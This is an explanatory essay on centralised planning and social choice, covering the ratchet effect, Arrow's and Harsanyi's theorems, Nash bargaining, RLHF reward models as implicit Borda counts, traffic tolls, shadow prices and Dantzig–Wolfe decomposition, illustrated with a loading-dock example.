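VCG makes honest reporting an agent's best strategy for a single decision. Most centres would make many decisions, and agents will expect today's reports to affect how they are treated later. At the dock, the landlord learns from A's honest report that Y is worth $12,000 to A, although A paid only $7,000, and he could raise the rent next year. A would have won Y and paid the same $7,000 with any report above $7,000, so it could have reported $8,000 and hidden how much more Y was worth to it.

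Economists call the general problem the ratchet effect: good performance today raises tomorrow's target. It was a familiar difficulty in Soviet planning, where a factory that beat its target could expect a higher one, so its manager had reason to hold back. Suppose a warehouse can handle 100 pallets a day and starts with a target of 80. Each year it earns a bonus of $1,000 for every daily pallet above target, and the next year's target is whatever it achieved. If q₀ is the starting target, qₜ is the daily output in year t and b is the bonus rate, the bonuses over T years add up to

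b(q₁ − q₀) + b(q₂ − q₁) + … + b(q_T − q_{T−1}) = b(q_T − q₀)

Everything between the starting target and the final year's output cancels out. The warehouse earns $20,000 whether it handles 100 pallets a day for all four years or coasts at 80 for three years and handles 100 only in the fourth.

A better-informed centre may well make this worse. An AI that revises targets every week leaves an agent less time to benefit from any improvement it reveals. The standard remedy is for the centre to fix the terms for several years and promise not to use what it learns in the meantime. That promise is hard to believe when the centre would gain by breaking it. Myerson models a similar temptation for a ruler who promises not to seize investors' capital. With the numbers in his main example, nobody invests unless breaking the promise would put the ruler's power at risk, and the ruler does best to accept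 a roughly even chance of losing it. An AI might have an advantage over a human planner if outsiders can confirm from its code that it deletes old reports, and can be sure that its owner can't change the code.

The centre can also base each agent's target on the results of similar agents. A warehouse that improves then raises other warehouses' targets but not its own. This works only if the warehouses are comparable and don't agree to slow down together.

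### Reading behaviour instead of asking

A capable AI could try to work out what Z is worth to firm B from gate records, delivery times and invoices instead of asking. This would often be more reliable, because it is usually easier for B to misstate a value than to change how it operates. But once B knows that the centre is watching, it may change its behaviour to influence what the centre infers, just as it might misreport if asked.

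Suppose the centre estimates how much a firm values a slot from how often its lorries arrive then, and twenty extra trips by B would make Z look like the best timetable. If each trip costs $150, B spends $3,000 to gain $4,000. The firms together lose $5,000 in value as before, plus $3,000 on pointless driving. If each trip costs $250, the extra trips would cost B $5,000, so it does better not to make them. Behavioural data are therefore most reliable when faking them costs more than the agent could gain. That may be true of lorry journeys, but it often won't be true of clicks and search queries, particularly if software can generate them.

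Computer scientists study this problem as strategic classification, in which people change what a model observes about them to get a better decision. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024), Sarah Cen and colleagues found evidence of similar behaviour among ordinary users in an experiment with a music player that recommended songs. Participants who were told that the algorithm mainly considered likes and dislikes used those buttons 1.9 times as much as participants who were told that it mainly considered listening time. In a survey, nearly half said they adapt their behaviour to recommendation systems in everyday life, and some said they ignore things they like to avoid getting too much of them. These users had little at stake, and a firm that could gain thousands of dollars would have more reason to learn what the centre measures.

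Agents can also withhold data, as some hospitals have done with patients in kidney exchanges. More sensors help, as does comparing an agent's records with those of others who have no interest in supporting its story. But the centre still needs payments even when it infers values from behaviour. If it charged VCG prices on the values it had inferred, B would owe $9,000 for getting Z whether it had lied in a report or sent decoy lorries, so it would have no reason to do either. I think behavioural data are best used to reduce how much the centre has to ask, while payments remove much of the motive to distort the answer.

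### Large markets

The most reassuring argument is that lying matters less when there are many agents. A seller who overstates a cost may raise the price when there is only one buyer and one seller. With thousands of sellers, the price barely moves, and the seller risks losing a good sale to a rival. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* lists many papers showing that trade approaches full efficiency as the numbers of buyers and sellers grow. One of them, by Aldo Rustichini, Mark Satterthwaite and Steven Williams (1994), studies a market where traders submit bids and a single price balances supply and demand. Having ten times as many traders on each side reduces the upper bound on misreporting by a factor of about 10, and the upper bound on the share of gains from trade that is lost by a factor of about 100.

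The result depends on fairly strict conditions: everyone trades units of the same good, each trader buys or sells only one unit, traders' values are independent, and each trader acts alone. An AI service that bargains for a third of the buyers would be one large agent, however many customers it had. Having many traders also helps less when the goods differ. For example, a national freight market with thousands of hauliers may have only three firms that want a particular dock on a particular morning.

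Even a small gain from lying can give agents a reason to lie. People may be honest because working out a profitable lie isn't worth the trouble, but an AI agent could calculate one for a few cents on every transaction. The centre can tolerate small lies that roughly cancel out. But if all the agents run the same software and skew their reports in the same direction, the centre may plan for demand that doesn't exist.

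## Choosing one objective for agents who disagree

Suppose every firm has truthfully told the landlord at the loading dock what each timetable is worth to it. He still has to decide what makes one timetable better than another, and three reasonable rules lead to three different timetables.

| Rule | X | Y | Z | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total value (thousands of dollars) | 12 | 17 | 12 | Y |
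| Majority vote on each pair | beats Y | beats neither | beats X and Y | Z |
| Highest value for the worst-off firm (thousands of dollars) | 4 | 2 | 0 | X |

Even under the first rule, the answer depends on how much weight each firm gets. Adding up the dollars counts a dollar to A the same as a dollar to B or C. If the landlord gives A's values half weight, perhaps because A is much richer, the totals become 10, 11 and 12, and Z wins instead of Y. He can't determine which rule or weights to use by collecting more data about the firms' values.

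### Arrow's theorem

He might hope for a better rule that nobody could reasonably reject. The economist Kenneth Arrow, while still a graduate student, proved a theorem that limits this hope. It concerns rules that turn the agents' rankings into one group ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives five conditions:

1. The rule works whatever rankings the agents turn out to have.
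2. It always produces a ranking from best to worst, possibly with ties, and never goes round in a circle.
3. If every agent prefers one outcome to another, the group ranking does too.
4. There is no dictator, meaning an agent whose strict preferences the group ranking always follows.
5. The group's ranking of two outcomes depends only on how the agents rank those two.

With three or more outcomes, no rule meets all five conditions. Majority voting, for example, fails the second. Suppose the firms' rankings were X-Y-Z, Y-Z-X and Z-X-Y. Two of the three firms would then prefer X to Y, two would prefer Y to Z, and two would prefer Z to X. The landlord could get any timetable he liked by choosing which pair to put to the vote first.

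People have tried to avoid this problem by relaxing one of the conditions, and the first is the easiest to relax. With an odd number of agents whose preferences are single-peaked, as they are at the dock, majority voting never cycles. But, as before, the landlord can rely on this only if he knows in advance that preferences will be single-peaked.

Relaxing the second condition doesn't help much. Suppose the group's strict preferences must be consistent but its ties need not be. Allan Gibbard showed that the only rules that then meet all the conditions give power to an oligarchy. The group prefers one outcome to another if all the oligarchs do, and any oligarch can block a group preference that goes against their own. If all three firms at the dock are oligarchs, every timetable ties with every other, because the firms don't agree about any pair.

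The points system from the previous section, known as the Borda count, violates the fifth condition. When the firms ranked truthfully, Z beat X by 4 points to 3. Suppose someone adds two slightly worse copies of X, and each firm ranks them just below X. With five options, a first choice earns four points, a second choice three, and so on down to none. X then beats Z by 9 points to 8, although every firm still ranks X and Z in the same order relative to each other. Whoever draws up the list of options can therefore influence the result.

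The AI could also ask agents to grade the outcomes instead of ranking them, then choose the outcome with the highest median grade. This method meets versions of all five conditions adapted to grades, and Arrow said late in life that his theorem didn't cover such methods. But the agents must mean the same thing by each grade. Suppose "good" means worth at least $5,000 and "poor" means worth less than $3,000, with "fair" in between. Z then has a median of "good" and wins. If B and C instead reserve "good" for timetables worth at least $10,000, all three timetables have a median of "fair". When agents' standards may differ this freely, grades contain no more usable information than rankings.

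The landlord could also use the amounts, as the first and third rules do. Amartya Sen, another economist, found that knowing the strength of each agent's preferences isn't enough to escape the impossibility. The landlord must also be able to compare the strength of one agent's preferences with another's.

### Harsanyi's weighted sum

The economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for adding. His theorem is about choices between gambles. It assumes that each agent judges a gamble by its expected utility, the average of the possible utilities weighted by their probabilities. The group must judge gambles in the same way, using the same probabilities. If every agent is indifferent between two gambles, the group must be indifferent too, and if every agent prefers one, so must the group. Apart from an irrelevant constant, the group's objective function must then be

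W = w₁u₁ + … + wₙuₙ

where w₁ to wₙ are fixed weights. The condition about indifference means that nothing but the agents' utilities can affect the group's score. An even gamble between two outcomes gives each agent the average of two utilities, and it has to give the group the average of two scores. A weighted sum is the only kind of formula that always turns averages into averages in this way.

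The theorem counts against X, the timetable that protects the worst-off firm, because no set of positive weights makes X the winner. An even gamble between Y and Z is worth 6 to A, 4 to B and 4.5 to C on average, while X is worth 4 to each. If the dollar values are also the firms' utilities, A and C prefer the gamble and B is indifferent. Firms that use the dock every day could get the same averages by alternating between Y and Z. Even a landlord who cares only about the worst-off firm should then drop X, because running Y on three days in eight and Z on the other five gives A and B an average of 4.5 each and C slightly more.

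The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that Harsanyi's assumptions ignore whether each person gets a fair chance. Suppose a hospital has one dose of a drug and two patients who need it equally. If both patients' utilities have equal weight, giving the dose to the first patient outright scores the same as tossing a coin for it, but most people think the coin toss is fairer. A defender of Harsanyi can reply that if the patients care about a fair chance, their utilities should reflect it.

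The theorem also doesn't supply the weights. In *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (2018), Desai, Critch and Russell consider a machine with two owners and note that the owners could bargain over the weights. A centre with authority over the agents might set the weights itself, though it may not have the right to do so.

### Comparing gains

The weights are hard to choose because utility has no natural unit. Multiplying all of A's utilities by ten would not change A's choices, but it would make A count for ten times as much in the sum. Arrow wrote that adding one person's utility to another's "seems to make no sense", so he built his theorem on rankings alone.

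Doing without comparisons between people also leads to odd results. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Peter is rich, Paul is poor, and some of Peter's money could be moved to Paul. Paul favors the transfer and Peter opposes it, and the same would be true if Paul were rich and Peter poor. A rule based only on who prefers what must therefore treat taking from the rich and taking from the poor the same way.

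People compare different people's gains and losses all the time, as when a doctor decides which patient to see first. The comparison often doesn't need to be exact. At the dock, Y has the highest weighted total whenever A's weight is more than 7/12 of the weight on B and C. The landlord only has to know whether a dollar to A counts for more than about 58 cents to the others, not whether a dollar matters equally to all three firms.

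Money is a convenient unit for comparing preferences, but using it gives richer people more influence. Suppose a city must send lorries past one of two houses. A household with an income of $200,000 would pay $1,000 to avoid them, and a household with an income of $20,000 would pay $300. A centre that minimises the total loss in dollars sends the lorries past the poorer household. Yet that household would give up 1.5% of its income to avoid them, and the richer one only 0.5%. If a given percentage of income matters equally to both, the centre has imposed the larger of the two losses. The VCG mechanism has the same bias when it uses dollar values. It can use weighted values instead, with payments adjusted to match, but someone must choose the weights.

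The usual defence of adding dollars is that the winners can compensate the losers. This works very well at the dock. If A pays B $4,000 and C $3,000 for accepting Y, the firms end up with 5, 6 and 6. No firm does worse than it would under X or Z, so the three rules no longer disagree. The argument is much weaker if the winners could pay but don't, because the poorer household then gets the lorries without being paid for them. Compensation also brings back the problem of honesty, because firms that expect to be paid for their losses have a reason to exaggerate them.

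### Bargaining and private choices

The mathematician John Nash proposed an objective in 1950 that needs no comparison between agents. It starts from what each agent would get if they failed to agree, which we can call dᵢ for agent i. Among the outcomes that leave no agent below this fallback, the Nash bargaining solution maximises the product of the gains:

(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂) × … × (uₙ − dₙ)

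Nash derived the formula for two parties from four conditions. The solution must be Pareto-efficient, treat parties in identical positions alike, and stay the same if someone changes the units of one party's utility or removes an option that nobody chose.

If no agreement means no deliveries, every firm's fallback is zero, and the products at the dock are 64 for X, 72 for Y and 0 for Z. Y wins, and halving A's values doesn't matter because it halves all three products. (Nash also allowed mixtures. If the firms can alternate, the best mixture is Y on about 57% of days and Z on the rest.)

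The choice depends heavily on the fallbacks, however. Suppose each firm could make $1,000 by unloading in the street. The product is then 27 for X and 22 for Y, while Z leaves A worse off than the street would, so X is chosen. An agent with a better fallback generally gets a better deal, however it came by that fallback. This is a good description of what people might agree to, but it's a doubtful standard of fairness if one side is desperate.

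Sen's liberal paradox, from 1970, shows that following unanimous preferences can conflict with letting people make their own personal choices. He imagined a prude, another man and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. The prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let the other man enjoy it. The other man would most like the prude to read it, but would rather read it himself than leave it unread. If each man decides for himself what to read, the other man reads the book and the prude doesn't. Yet both would prefer the prude to be the one reading it. A central optimiser that acted on this shared preference would give the book to the prude, overriding both men's choices about their own reading.

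Sen proved that no rule can follow every unanimous preference, give at least two people the final say over some private matter, and work for every possible set of preferences. The two men could sign a contract, but someone would have to check that the prude was really reading.

A centre can avoid the problem by leaving private matters out of its plan, or by ignoring people's preferences about how others live. Either way, it will sometimes miss an outcome that everyone would have preferred. Letting people choose their own books seems worth that loss. The centre also needs a list of things it must not optimise, and this list can't come from the objective function.

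### Disagreement about the facts

So far the agents have disagreed only about what they want, but they may also disagree about what will happen. Harsanyi's theorem assumes that everyone uses the same probabilities, and it fails when they don't.

*Philippe Mongin*, a memorial article about the French economist, mentions two sides that agree to go to war because each is confident of winning. Suppose victory is worth 10 to each side, defeat −20 and peace 0. If each side thinks it has an 80% chance of winning, it expects 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 from war and prefers it to peace. But one side will lose, so the two results add up to 10 − 20 = −10, whatever the true odds.

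An objective that weights the countries equally can't favour this war, whatever each country's chance of winning, although both countries want it. The group could prefer war only if it gave one country's interests much more weight and thought that country likely to win. *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty* (2022) recounts Mongin's 1995 proof that this kind of conflict is general. Suppose the group must have one set of probabilities and one set of utilities, and must follow every unanimous preference. When the agents' beliefs and values differ, it can do this only by letting one agent dictate, apart from special cases. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) adds a related impossibility result for agents who have the same range of possible probabilities.

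One response is to stop treating every unanimous preference as binding. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, written in 1997, Mongin (2015) argued that agreement should carry weight only if people also agree on their reasons. On his view, a planner has to consider the probabilities and utilities behind each preference, and may then refuse the war even though both countries ask for it. The centre therefore needs to know what each agent believes as well as what it values, and must sometimes overrule everyone at once.

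The other response is to keep following unanimous preferences and give up the fixed weights. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, worked out what this requires of a machine that acts for people with different beliefs. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, illustrate the result with Alice and Bob, whose robot will divide a cake between them. Each values half the cake at 20 and the whole cake at 30. Alice is 90% sure the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure it will be green.

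They could agree to share the cake equally, which gives each of them 20. But suppose the robot gives the whole cake to Alice if the cake is red and to Bob if it's green. Each then expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this arrangement, even though neither cares about the colour. A robot that maximises a sum with fixed weights can't give them both 27. If the weights are equal, it shares the cake, and if they are unequal enough, it gives the whole cake to the same person whatever the colour.

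To be Pareto-efficient by Alice's and Bob's own expectations, the robot has to multiply each person's weight by the probability that person gave to what the robot observes. With equal starting weights and a red cake, Alice's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Giving Alice the whole cake then scores 0.45 × 30 = 13.5, while sharing it scores (0.45 + 0.05) × 20 = 10. The robot must also use each person's own beliefs when valuing an action for them. This avoids Mongin's impossibility because the robot no longer combines a single set of beliefs with fixed values.

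Over many observations, the shift can become extreme. Suppose B and C jointly own a scheduling AI, and B thinks each day has an 80% chance of being busy while C thinks the chance is 50%. After ten busy days in a row, B's weight relative to C's has grown by a factor of 1.6¹⁰, or about 110. C's interests would barely count, only because C made a poor forecast.

The cake is also an example of what Mongin called spurious unanimity. Whatever its colour, Alice and Bob get a total of 30 under the bet, when they could have had 40 by sharing. Critch and Russell answer that people may refuse to share a powerful AI unless the terms look good to each of them, and that two nations might otherwise race to build their own. This argument is strong when the parties can walk away, but much weaker for a centre that already has authority over its agents and can see that their hopes are incompatible. Critch and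 Russell also assume that each side knows the other's beliefs and still disagrees, and they acknowledge that whichever side loses the bet must be willing to keep to the bargain afterwards.

### Pooled preferences in AI training

AI companies already choose an objective for people who disagree when they train language models on human feedback. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), human annotators pick the better of two answers to the same prompt. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, which gives each answer a score, r. They then train the language model to produce high-scoring answers without drifting too far from its earlier behaviour.

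The reward model usually follows the Bradley–Terry formula, in which the probability that an annotator prefers answer y to answer z is

1 / (1 + e^(r(z) − r(y)))

The formula treats disagreement as noise around one correct set of scores. If annotators really want different things, fitting the formula combines their preferences. With unlimited data and a separate score for each answer, the fitted scores rank answers by how often people prefer them to a randomly drawn alternative, which is the Borda count. Mathematicians had known versions of this result for decades before Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) applied it to RLHF in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They were studying hidden context, or facts about the annotators that affect their choices but don't appear in the data.

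If the three firms at the dock were the annotators and the timetables were the answers, the reward model would rank Z first, X second and Y last, even though Y has the highest total value. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) compares the training formula to a hidden ballot box, because it determines whose preferences win though nobody chose a voting rule.

The Borda count's sensitivity to copies matters here too, because a language model can produce many paraphrases of the same answer. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, describe a remedy that gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours, though the designers then have to decide what counts as close. A real reward model also can't score each answer independently. It has to fit all the comparisons with one set of parameters, so it may rank a pair the wrong way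 round even when every annotator agrees about it. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) is part of the research that tries to restore guarantees such as following a unanimous preference.

Training can then magnify small differences in score, so that an answer annotators only narrowly prefer can become a large majority of what the model writes. In the idealised version of RLHF, training multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor proportional to e^(βr), where r is the answer's score and β sets how strongly training favours high scores. If β is 20, a lead of only 0.1 in score multiplies the odds of one answer over another by about 7.4.

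Choices between pairs also leave out how strongly people feel. Halpern and colleagues compare an answer worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the population and 1 to the other half. Both average 2, but Nash's objective, which is the product of the utilities when fallbacks are zero, is 4 for the first answer and 3 for the second. If each annotator makes only one comparison, the developers can't distinguish a population that hardly cares from two camps with strong opposing views. Two comparisons per annotator are enough under certain conditions, and the time people take to choose may also help.

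Researchers have proposed replacing the Borda count with a maximal lottery. This method always chooses an answer that beats every other in a majority vote, if there is one, and spreads its choices across several answers if people's preferences go round in a circle. Halpern and colleagues report that, when annotators choose consistently, it has the best possible worst-case guarantee for average utility among methods that use one anonymous comparison per annotator. The guarantee gets weaker as annotators become more consistent, because someone who always picks the better answer reveals nothing about how much better it is. At the dock, the maximal lottery would always choose Z, because the comparisons don't show how much A gains from Y.

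Other researchers try to avoid a single objective by training separate reward models for groups that disagree, showing users several answers, or adapting the model to each person. This works for many chatbot questions, because two people can receive different answers without affecting each other. It can't remove the conflict at the dock, where all three firms must share one timetable. Personalized answers also risk reinforcing what each user already believes.

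### Stating the objective openly

Supporters of central optimisation can fairly say that these theorems apply to any institution that has to combine conflicting preferences, such as a parliament, committee or court. Markets also give some people's interests more weight than others'. The economist Takashi Negishi showed in 1960 that, under standard conditions, a competitive market reaches an outcome that maximises a weighted sum of utilities. Nobody votes on these weights, and few people know about them, but they are largest for the people to whom an extra dollar matters least, who are generally the rich.

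A central optimiser at least needs a written objective, which other people can examine. They can ask why A has half weight, rerun the calculation with different weights, and see who gains. Halpern and colleagues make a similar case for applying voting theory to AI training, because it makes a method's value judgements easier to see and compare.

The argument works better for a formula like the landlord's than for a reward model with billions of parameters, which nobody can read in the same way. A published objective can still be a poor measure of what people want, and a powerful optimiser can do serious damage by maximising it. Leaving some things unstated can also be useful. Members of a parliament can vote for the same law for different reasons, without agreeing on how to weigh one group against another. If they had to settle the weights first, they might never pass anything.

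A centre can reduce this difficulty by publishing the range of weights that lead to the same plan. At the dock, the plan stays the same as long as A's weight is more than 7/12 of the others'.

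## Carrying out the plan by orders, recommendations or prices

Once the centre has chosen an objective and computed the best plan, it still has to get the agents to carry it out. It can order each agent to do its part, recommend a part that the agent will want to play, or set prices that lead agents to carry out the plan when they choose for themselves.

### Orders

An order needs monitoring and a penalty. If disobeying gains an agent g and the centre catches disobedience with probability p, the penalty P has to satisfy

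p × P > g

On Pigou's roads, a driver whom the plan puts on the first road saves almost 30 minutes by switching. If cameras catch one offender in ten, the fine must be equivalent to five hours of travel to deter switching. If the cameras also wrongly fine 1% of obedient drivers, those who obey lose the equivalent of three minutes a trip on average.

AI can help a good deal with enforcing orders, because catching more offenders allows smaller fines. If a system catches nine offenders in ten, a fine worth only about 34 minutes is enough. AI helps less when no sensor records the required behavior, such as how carefully a mechanic checks a brake. A fine also can't take more than the agent has, so it may not deter a firm close to bankruptcy.

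### Recommendations

A centre that can't punish agents can still recommend actions to them. The lecture notes *NETS 412* (Roth, 2017) give the example of two drivers who meet at a crossing. If one goes and the other stops, the one who goes gets 1 and the other gets 0. If both stop, each gets 0, and if both go, they crash and each gets −100. Without a signal, in equilibrium either the same driver always gives way or both choose at random. In the random equilibrium, each driver stops with probability 100/101 and gets 0 on average, and they occasionally crash.

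A traffic light picks one driver at random and shows that driver green and the other red. A driver who sees red knows that the other has green, so going would lose them 100. A driver who sees green knows that the other will stop, so going earns 1 instead of 0. Both obey, and each gets 1/2 on average.

This is a correlated equilibrium. The centre draws a joint plan from a probability distribution σ and tells each agent only its own part. Obedience requires that, for every agent i, every recommendation aᵢ and every alternative aᵢ′,

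Σ σ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) ≥ Σ σ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) uᵢ(aᵢ′, a₋ᵢ)

where a₋ᵢ stands for what the centre tells the others, and the sums run over all its possible values. The probabilities enter only as weights, so the centre can find its best obedient plan with a linear programme, as Bergemann and Morris (2019), in *Information Design*, point out. The programme has one unknown for each joint plan, however, and with many agents that is a vast number.

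A centre that knows more than the agents can also get them to follow its recommendations by withholding some of what it knows. In one of Bergemann and Morris's examples, a government wants a firm to invest. Investing earns 0.55 in a good market and loses 1 in a bad one, and the two are equally likely. A firm that knows only these odds won't invest, and a fully informed firm invests half the time. If the government says "invest" whenever the market is good and also in 55% of bad markets, a firm that hears "invest" expects to break even exactly. It therefore has no reason to disobey, and it invests 77.5% of the time. The government must commit to its rule in advance, and the method works less well on firms with good information of their own.

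Recommendations can't help on Pigou's roads, because drivers whom the centre sends to the slower first road will always switch.

### Rival fleets on Pigou's roads

The same drivers travel every day, though, so a planner could punish disobedience today with slower trips later. *When Competition Helps* (Geffner, Karpas and Tennenholtz, 2025) studies when such a threat works for self-driving cars that get their routes from one or more planners, such as rival taxi companies. The planners can't charge or fine anyone, and the cars can ignore their routes. If all the cars obey, the planners rotate them between the roads, and each car's trips average 45 minutes.

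Geffner and colleagues require individual rationality, meaning that no group of a planner's cars gains in the long run by ignoring the planner's routes. They also require resilience to competition, meaning that no planner can shorten its own cars' trips by departing from the agreed strategy. They rule out collective punishments, in which a planner on some day chooses a routing even though another would have been quicker for every planner's cars.

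The planners can punish disobedience only by crowding the second road. Without collective punishments, they can't put more cars there than they would if each planner minimised its own cars' travel time that day. For n planners of equal size, that limit is n/(n + 1) of all cars.

| Equal planners | Share on the second road when each routes for its own cars | Trip for a car that always takes it |
|---|---|---|
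| 1 | 1/2 | 30 minutes |
| 2 | 2/3 | 40 minutes |
| 4 | 4/5 | 48 minutes |
| 10 | 10/11 | 55 minutes |

A single planner's best routing for its own cars is the global optimum, so any punishment would worsen its own result. A car that disobeys therefore gets a 30-minute trip every day. Four planners can respond to disobedience with 12 days of selfish routing. On each of those days, the offender's trip takes at least three minutes longer than the usual average. The total loss of at least 36 minutes outweighs the half-hour saved by disobeying, if drivers care enough about the future.

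More generally, planners can meet all these requirements and still reach the optimum if each has less than a quarter of the cars. If there are only one or two planners, or one planner has more than half the cars, no strategy can satisfy both individual rationality and the ban on collective punishments.

Tomašev and colleagues cite this result in support of decentralised coordination, but their summary is broader than the theorem. They say that planners who directly control most of the vehicles cannot satisfy both individual rationality and resilience to competition. Those two requirements conflict when there is a single planner. For two planners, or one with more than half the cars, the proven conflict is between individual rationality and the ban on collective punishments. The proofs also cover only Pigou's two roads, though Geffner and colleagues conjecture that the result extends to other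 networks.

The result also doesn't show that more planners are better in general. *Fighting for Routes* finds that as the number of competing planners grows, routing moves from the social optimum to the inefficient pattern that drivers produce by themselves. The table shows the same tendency. When ten planners route selfishly, 91% of the cars take the second road. Competition helps only because it makes the threat believable, and a single planner who can charge drivers doesn't need the threat.

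### A toll worth half an hour

Suppose the centre charges each driver on the second road a toll worth half an hour of travel. Taking that road is now equivalent to x + ½ hours of travel, and the first road still takes 1 hour. Drivers keep joining the second road until x = ½, which is the optimum. The toll equals the delay that one more driver causes the others at that point.

Each driver's travel time and toll together are still equivalent to an hour, the same as when everyone took the second road. The only gain is the toll revenue, which is worth 15 minutes per driver. Every driver gains that much if the centre shares the revenue equally, but nothing if the centre keeps it.

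Tolls can work better than orders when the centre's information is out of date. When engineers improved the second road without the centre finding out, the old orders gave an average trip of 37.5 minutes. Under the old toll, all the drivers would take the improved road and arrive in 30 minutes, which is optimal. If the road instead deteriorated so that it took 2x hours, the old orders would give an average of 60 minutes. The old toll would send only a quarter of the drivers down it, for an average of 52.5 minutes, which is again optimal.

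This works neatly because the delay is proportional to traffic. If the delay were x², the right toll would be 40 minutes. Even a poorly set toll can help. In the original example, a toll of only 15 minutes puts three-quarters of the drivers on the second road and achieves three-quarters of the possible saving.

### Kantorovich's multipliers

Shadow prices extend the idea of the toll to any scarce resource. In the plant that made pumps and valves, a tonne of steel had a shadow price of 1 point and an hour of work had a shadow price of 3 points. Suppose a foreman considers making brackets, which score 6 points each and need one tonne of steel and two hours of work. Those resources are worth 7 points elsewhere, so he can reject the idea without seeing the rest of the plan.

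The Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich worked out how to calculate such numbers in 1939, after a plywood trust asked him how to divide different kinds of wood among its machines. He called them resolving multipliers. Suppose a workshop makes chairs, each from one seat and one frame. In an hour, its old machine can make 10 seats or 20 frames, and its new machine can make 30 seats or 30 frames.

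1. Give each part a trial value and have each machine make whatever earns most. If a seat counts for 3 and a frame for 1, both machines make seats, and there are no frames.
2. Lower the value of the part in surplus. With a seat at 1.5, the old machine switches to frames, and the workshop gets 30 seats and 20 frames.
3. Continue until the parts can match. With both values at 1, the old machine still makes frames and the new one earns the same either way. If it spends 50 minutes on seats and 10 on frames, the workshop gets 25 of each.

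The multipliers also prove that this plan is the best. At these values the two machines can produce at most 20 + 30 = 50 of value an hour, and each chair uses 2, so no plan can produce more than 25 chairs an hour. But the multipliers don't determine how the new machine should split its hour, so somebody still has to give that instruction.

### Exchanging prices and proposals

Kantorovich's planner knows what every machine can do. In 1960 the mathematicians George Dantzig and Philip Wolfe published a method, now called Dantzig–Wolfe decomposition, for a centre that lacks this knowledge. Suppose two plants share 100 tonnes of steel, and only their managers know how many points each plant can score with it. The north plant can score 4 points a tonne on its first 40 tonnes and 2 on the next 40. The south plant can score 3 points a tonne on its first 40 tonnes and 1 on the next 40.

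In each round, the centre posts a price for steel, and each plant replies with the plan that has the highest score after subtracting the cost of its steel. The centre then solves a small linear programme to find the best mixture of all the plans proposed so far, with doing nothing as another option. The solution also gives the price for the next round.

| Round | Price of steel | New proposals | Best total score |
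|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | North: 80 tonnes, 240 points. South: 80 tonnes, 160 points | 280 |
| 2 | 2 | South: 40 tonnes, 120 points | 300 |
| 3 | 3 | North: 40 tonnes, 160 points | 320 |
| 4 | 2 | None that helps | 320 |

In round 1 the plants together ask for 160 tonnes. The centre gives the north plant its 80 and the south plant a quarter of its proposal. An extra tonne would go to the south plant and score 2 points, so 2 becomes the next price. By round 4 no plant can improve on its earlier proposals, which proves that the centre's plan is the global optimum. The south plant gets 40 tonnes and the north plant gets 60, halfway between its two proposals. The centre has to tell the north plant to use 60, because at a price of 2 the plant would do equally well with 40 or 80.

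The centre never learns how either plant works inside. With 100 plants and 50 shared resources, the centre sends 50 prices each round and receives 5,100 numbers in reply, so 20 rounds take 103,000 numbers. By comparison, disclosing the inner workings of a single plant with 1,000 processes and 500 internal limits would take a table of 500,000 entries, though many might be blank. But the number of rounds is hard to predict. Grassi tested a related method with up to 10 million agents, which adjust to posted prices in small steps. The work per round grew roughly in proportion to the number of agents. For objectives that add up losses across agents, the number of rounds did too, so doubling the agents would roughly quadruple the total work.

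The method also depends on honest proposals. If the plants get steel free, each has a reason to exaggerate its score. If they pay the final price, the north plant earns 200 − 120 = 80 points by being honest. If it hides its use for the second 40 tonnes, the price falls to 1 and the plant earns 160 − 40 = 120 points, but the true total drops from 320 to 300.

Convexity matters too, because the final plan has the north plant running halfway between two proposals. If that plant can use only 40 or 80 tonnes, no price makes the two plants request a combined total of exactly 100 tonnes.

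### Prices or quantities?

A centre could also reverse the exchange by assigning steel to each plant and asking what one more tonne would be worth. The economist Martin Weitzman argued in 1974 that neither version has a basic advantage in information. He then compared setting prices with setting quantities when the centre must choose one before it knows the agents' costs.

Suppose a firm is cleaning up waste. The tenth tonne is worth $30 to the neighbours and is expected to cost $30 to clean up, but the cost of every tonne may turn out $4 higher or lower, with equal chances. Each further tonne costs $2 more than the last and is worth $1 less. If the centre orders 10 tonnes, it gets 10 whatever the cost. If it pays $30 a tonne, the firm cleans up 8 tonnes when costs are high and 12 when they are low. The best amounts are about 8.7 and 11.3, so the price makes the firm adjust too much but still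 comes closer than the order does.

Bourany (2023), in *Price vs Quantity*, sets out the model behind Weitzman's formula for the average advantage of the price:

Δ = σ²(B″ + C″) / (2C″²)

σ² is the variance of the cost error, here 4² = 16. C″ is how fast the cost of another tonne rises, and B″, which is negative, is how fast its benefit changes. In this case Δ = 16 × (−1 + 2)/(2 × 4) = $2 in favour of the price. If each further tonne were worth $6 less than the last, perhaps because the waste is dangerous above a certain level, Δ would be −$8 and the order would be better. Uncertainty about the benefit drops out if it is unrelated to the cost error, since the firm reacts to it under neither instrument.

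The rule is therefore to use a price when the marginal benefit curve is flatter than the marginal cost curve, and a quantity when it is steeper. *Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions* (Weitzman, 2019) extends this rule to governments whose pollution affects one another. If the governments' uncertainties are independent, each should still apply the rule to its own costs and benefits.

An AI that predicts costs better makes σ² smaller, so the choice of instrument matters less, but it doesn't change which one is better. The centre could also post a sliding price that falls by $1 with each further tonne, as the benefit does. The firm would then clean up the best amount in both cases. A sliding price is harder to set when many firms clean up the same river, because the value of one firm's work depends on how much the others do.

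### Leaving the plan

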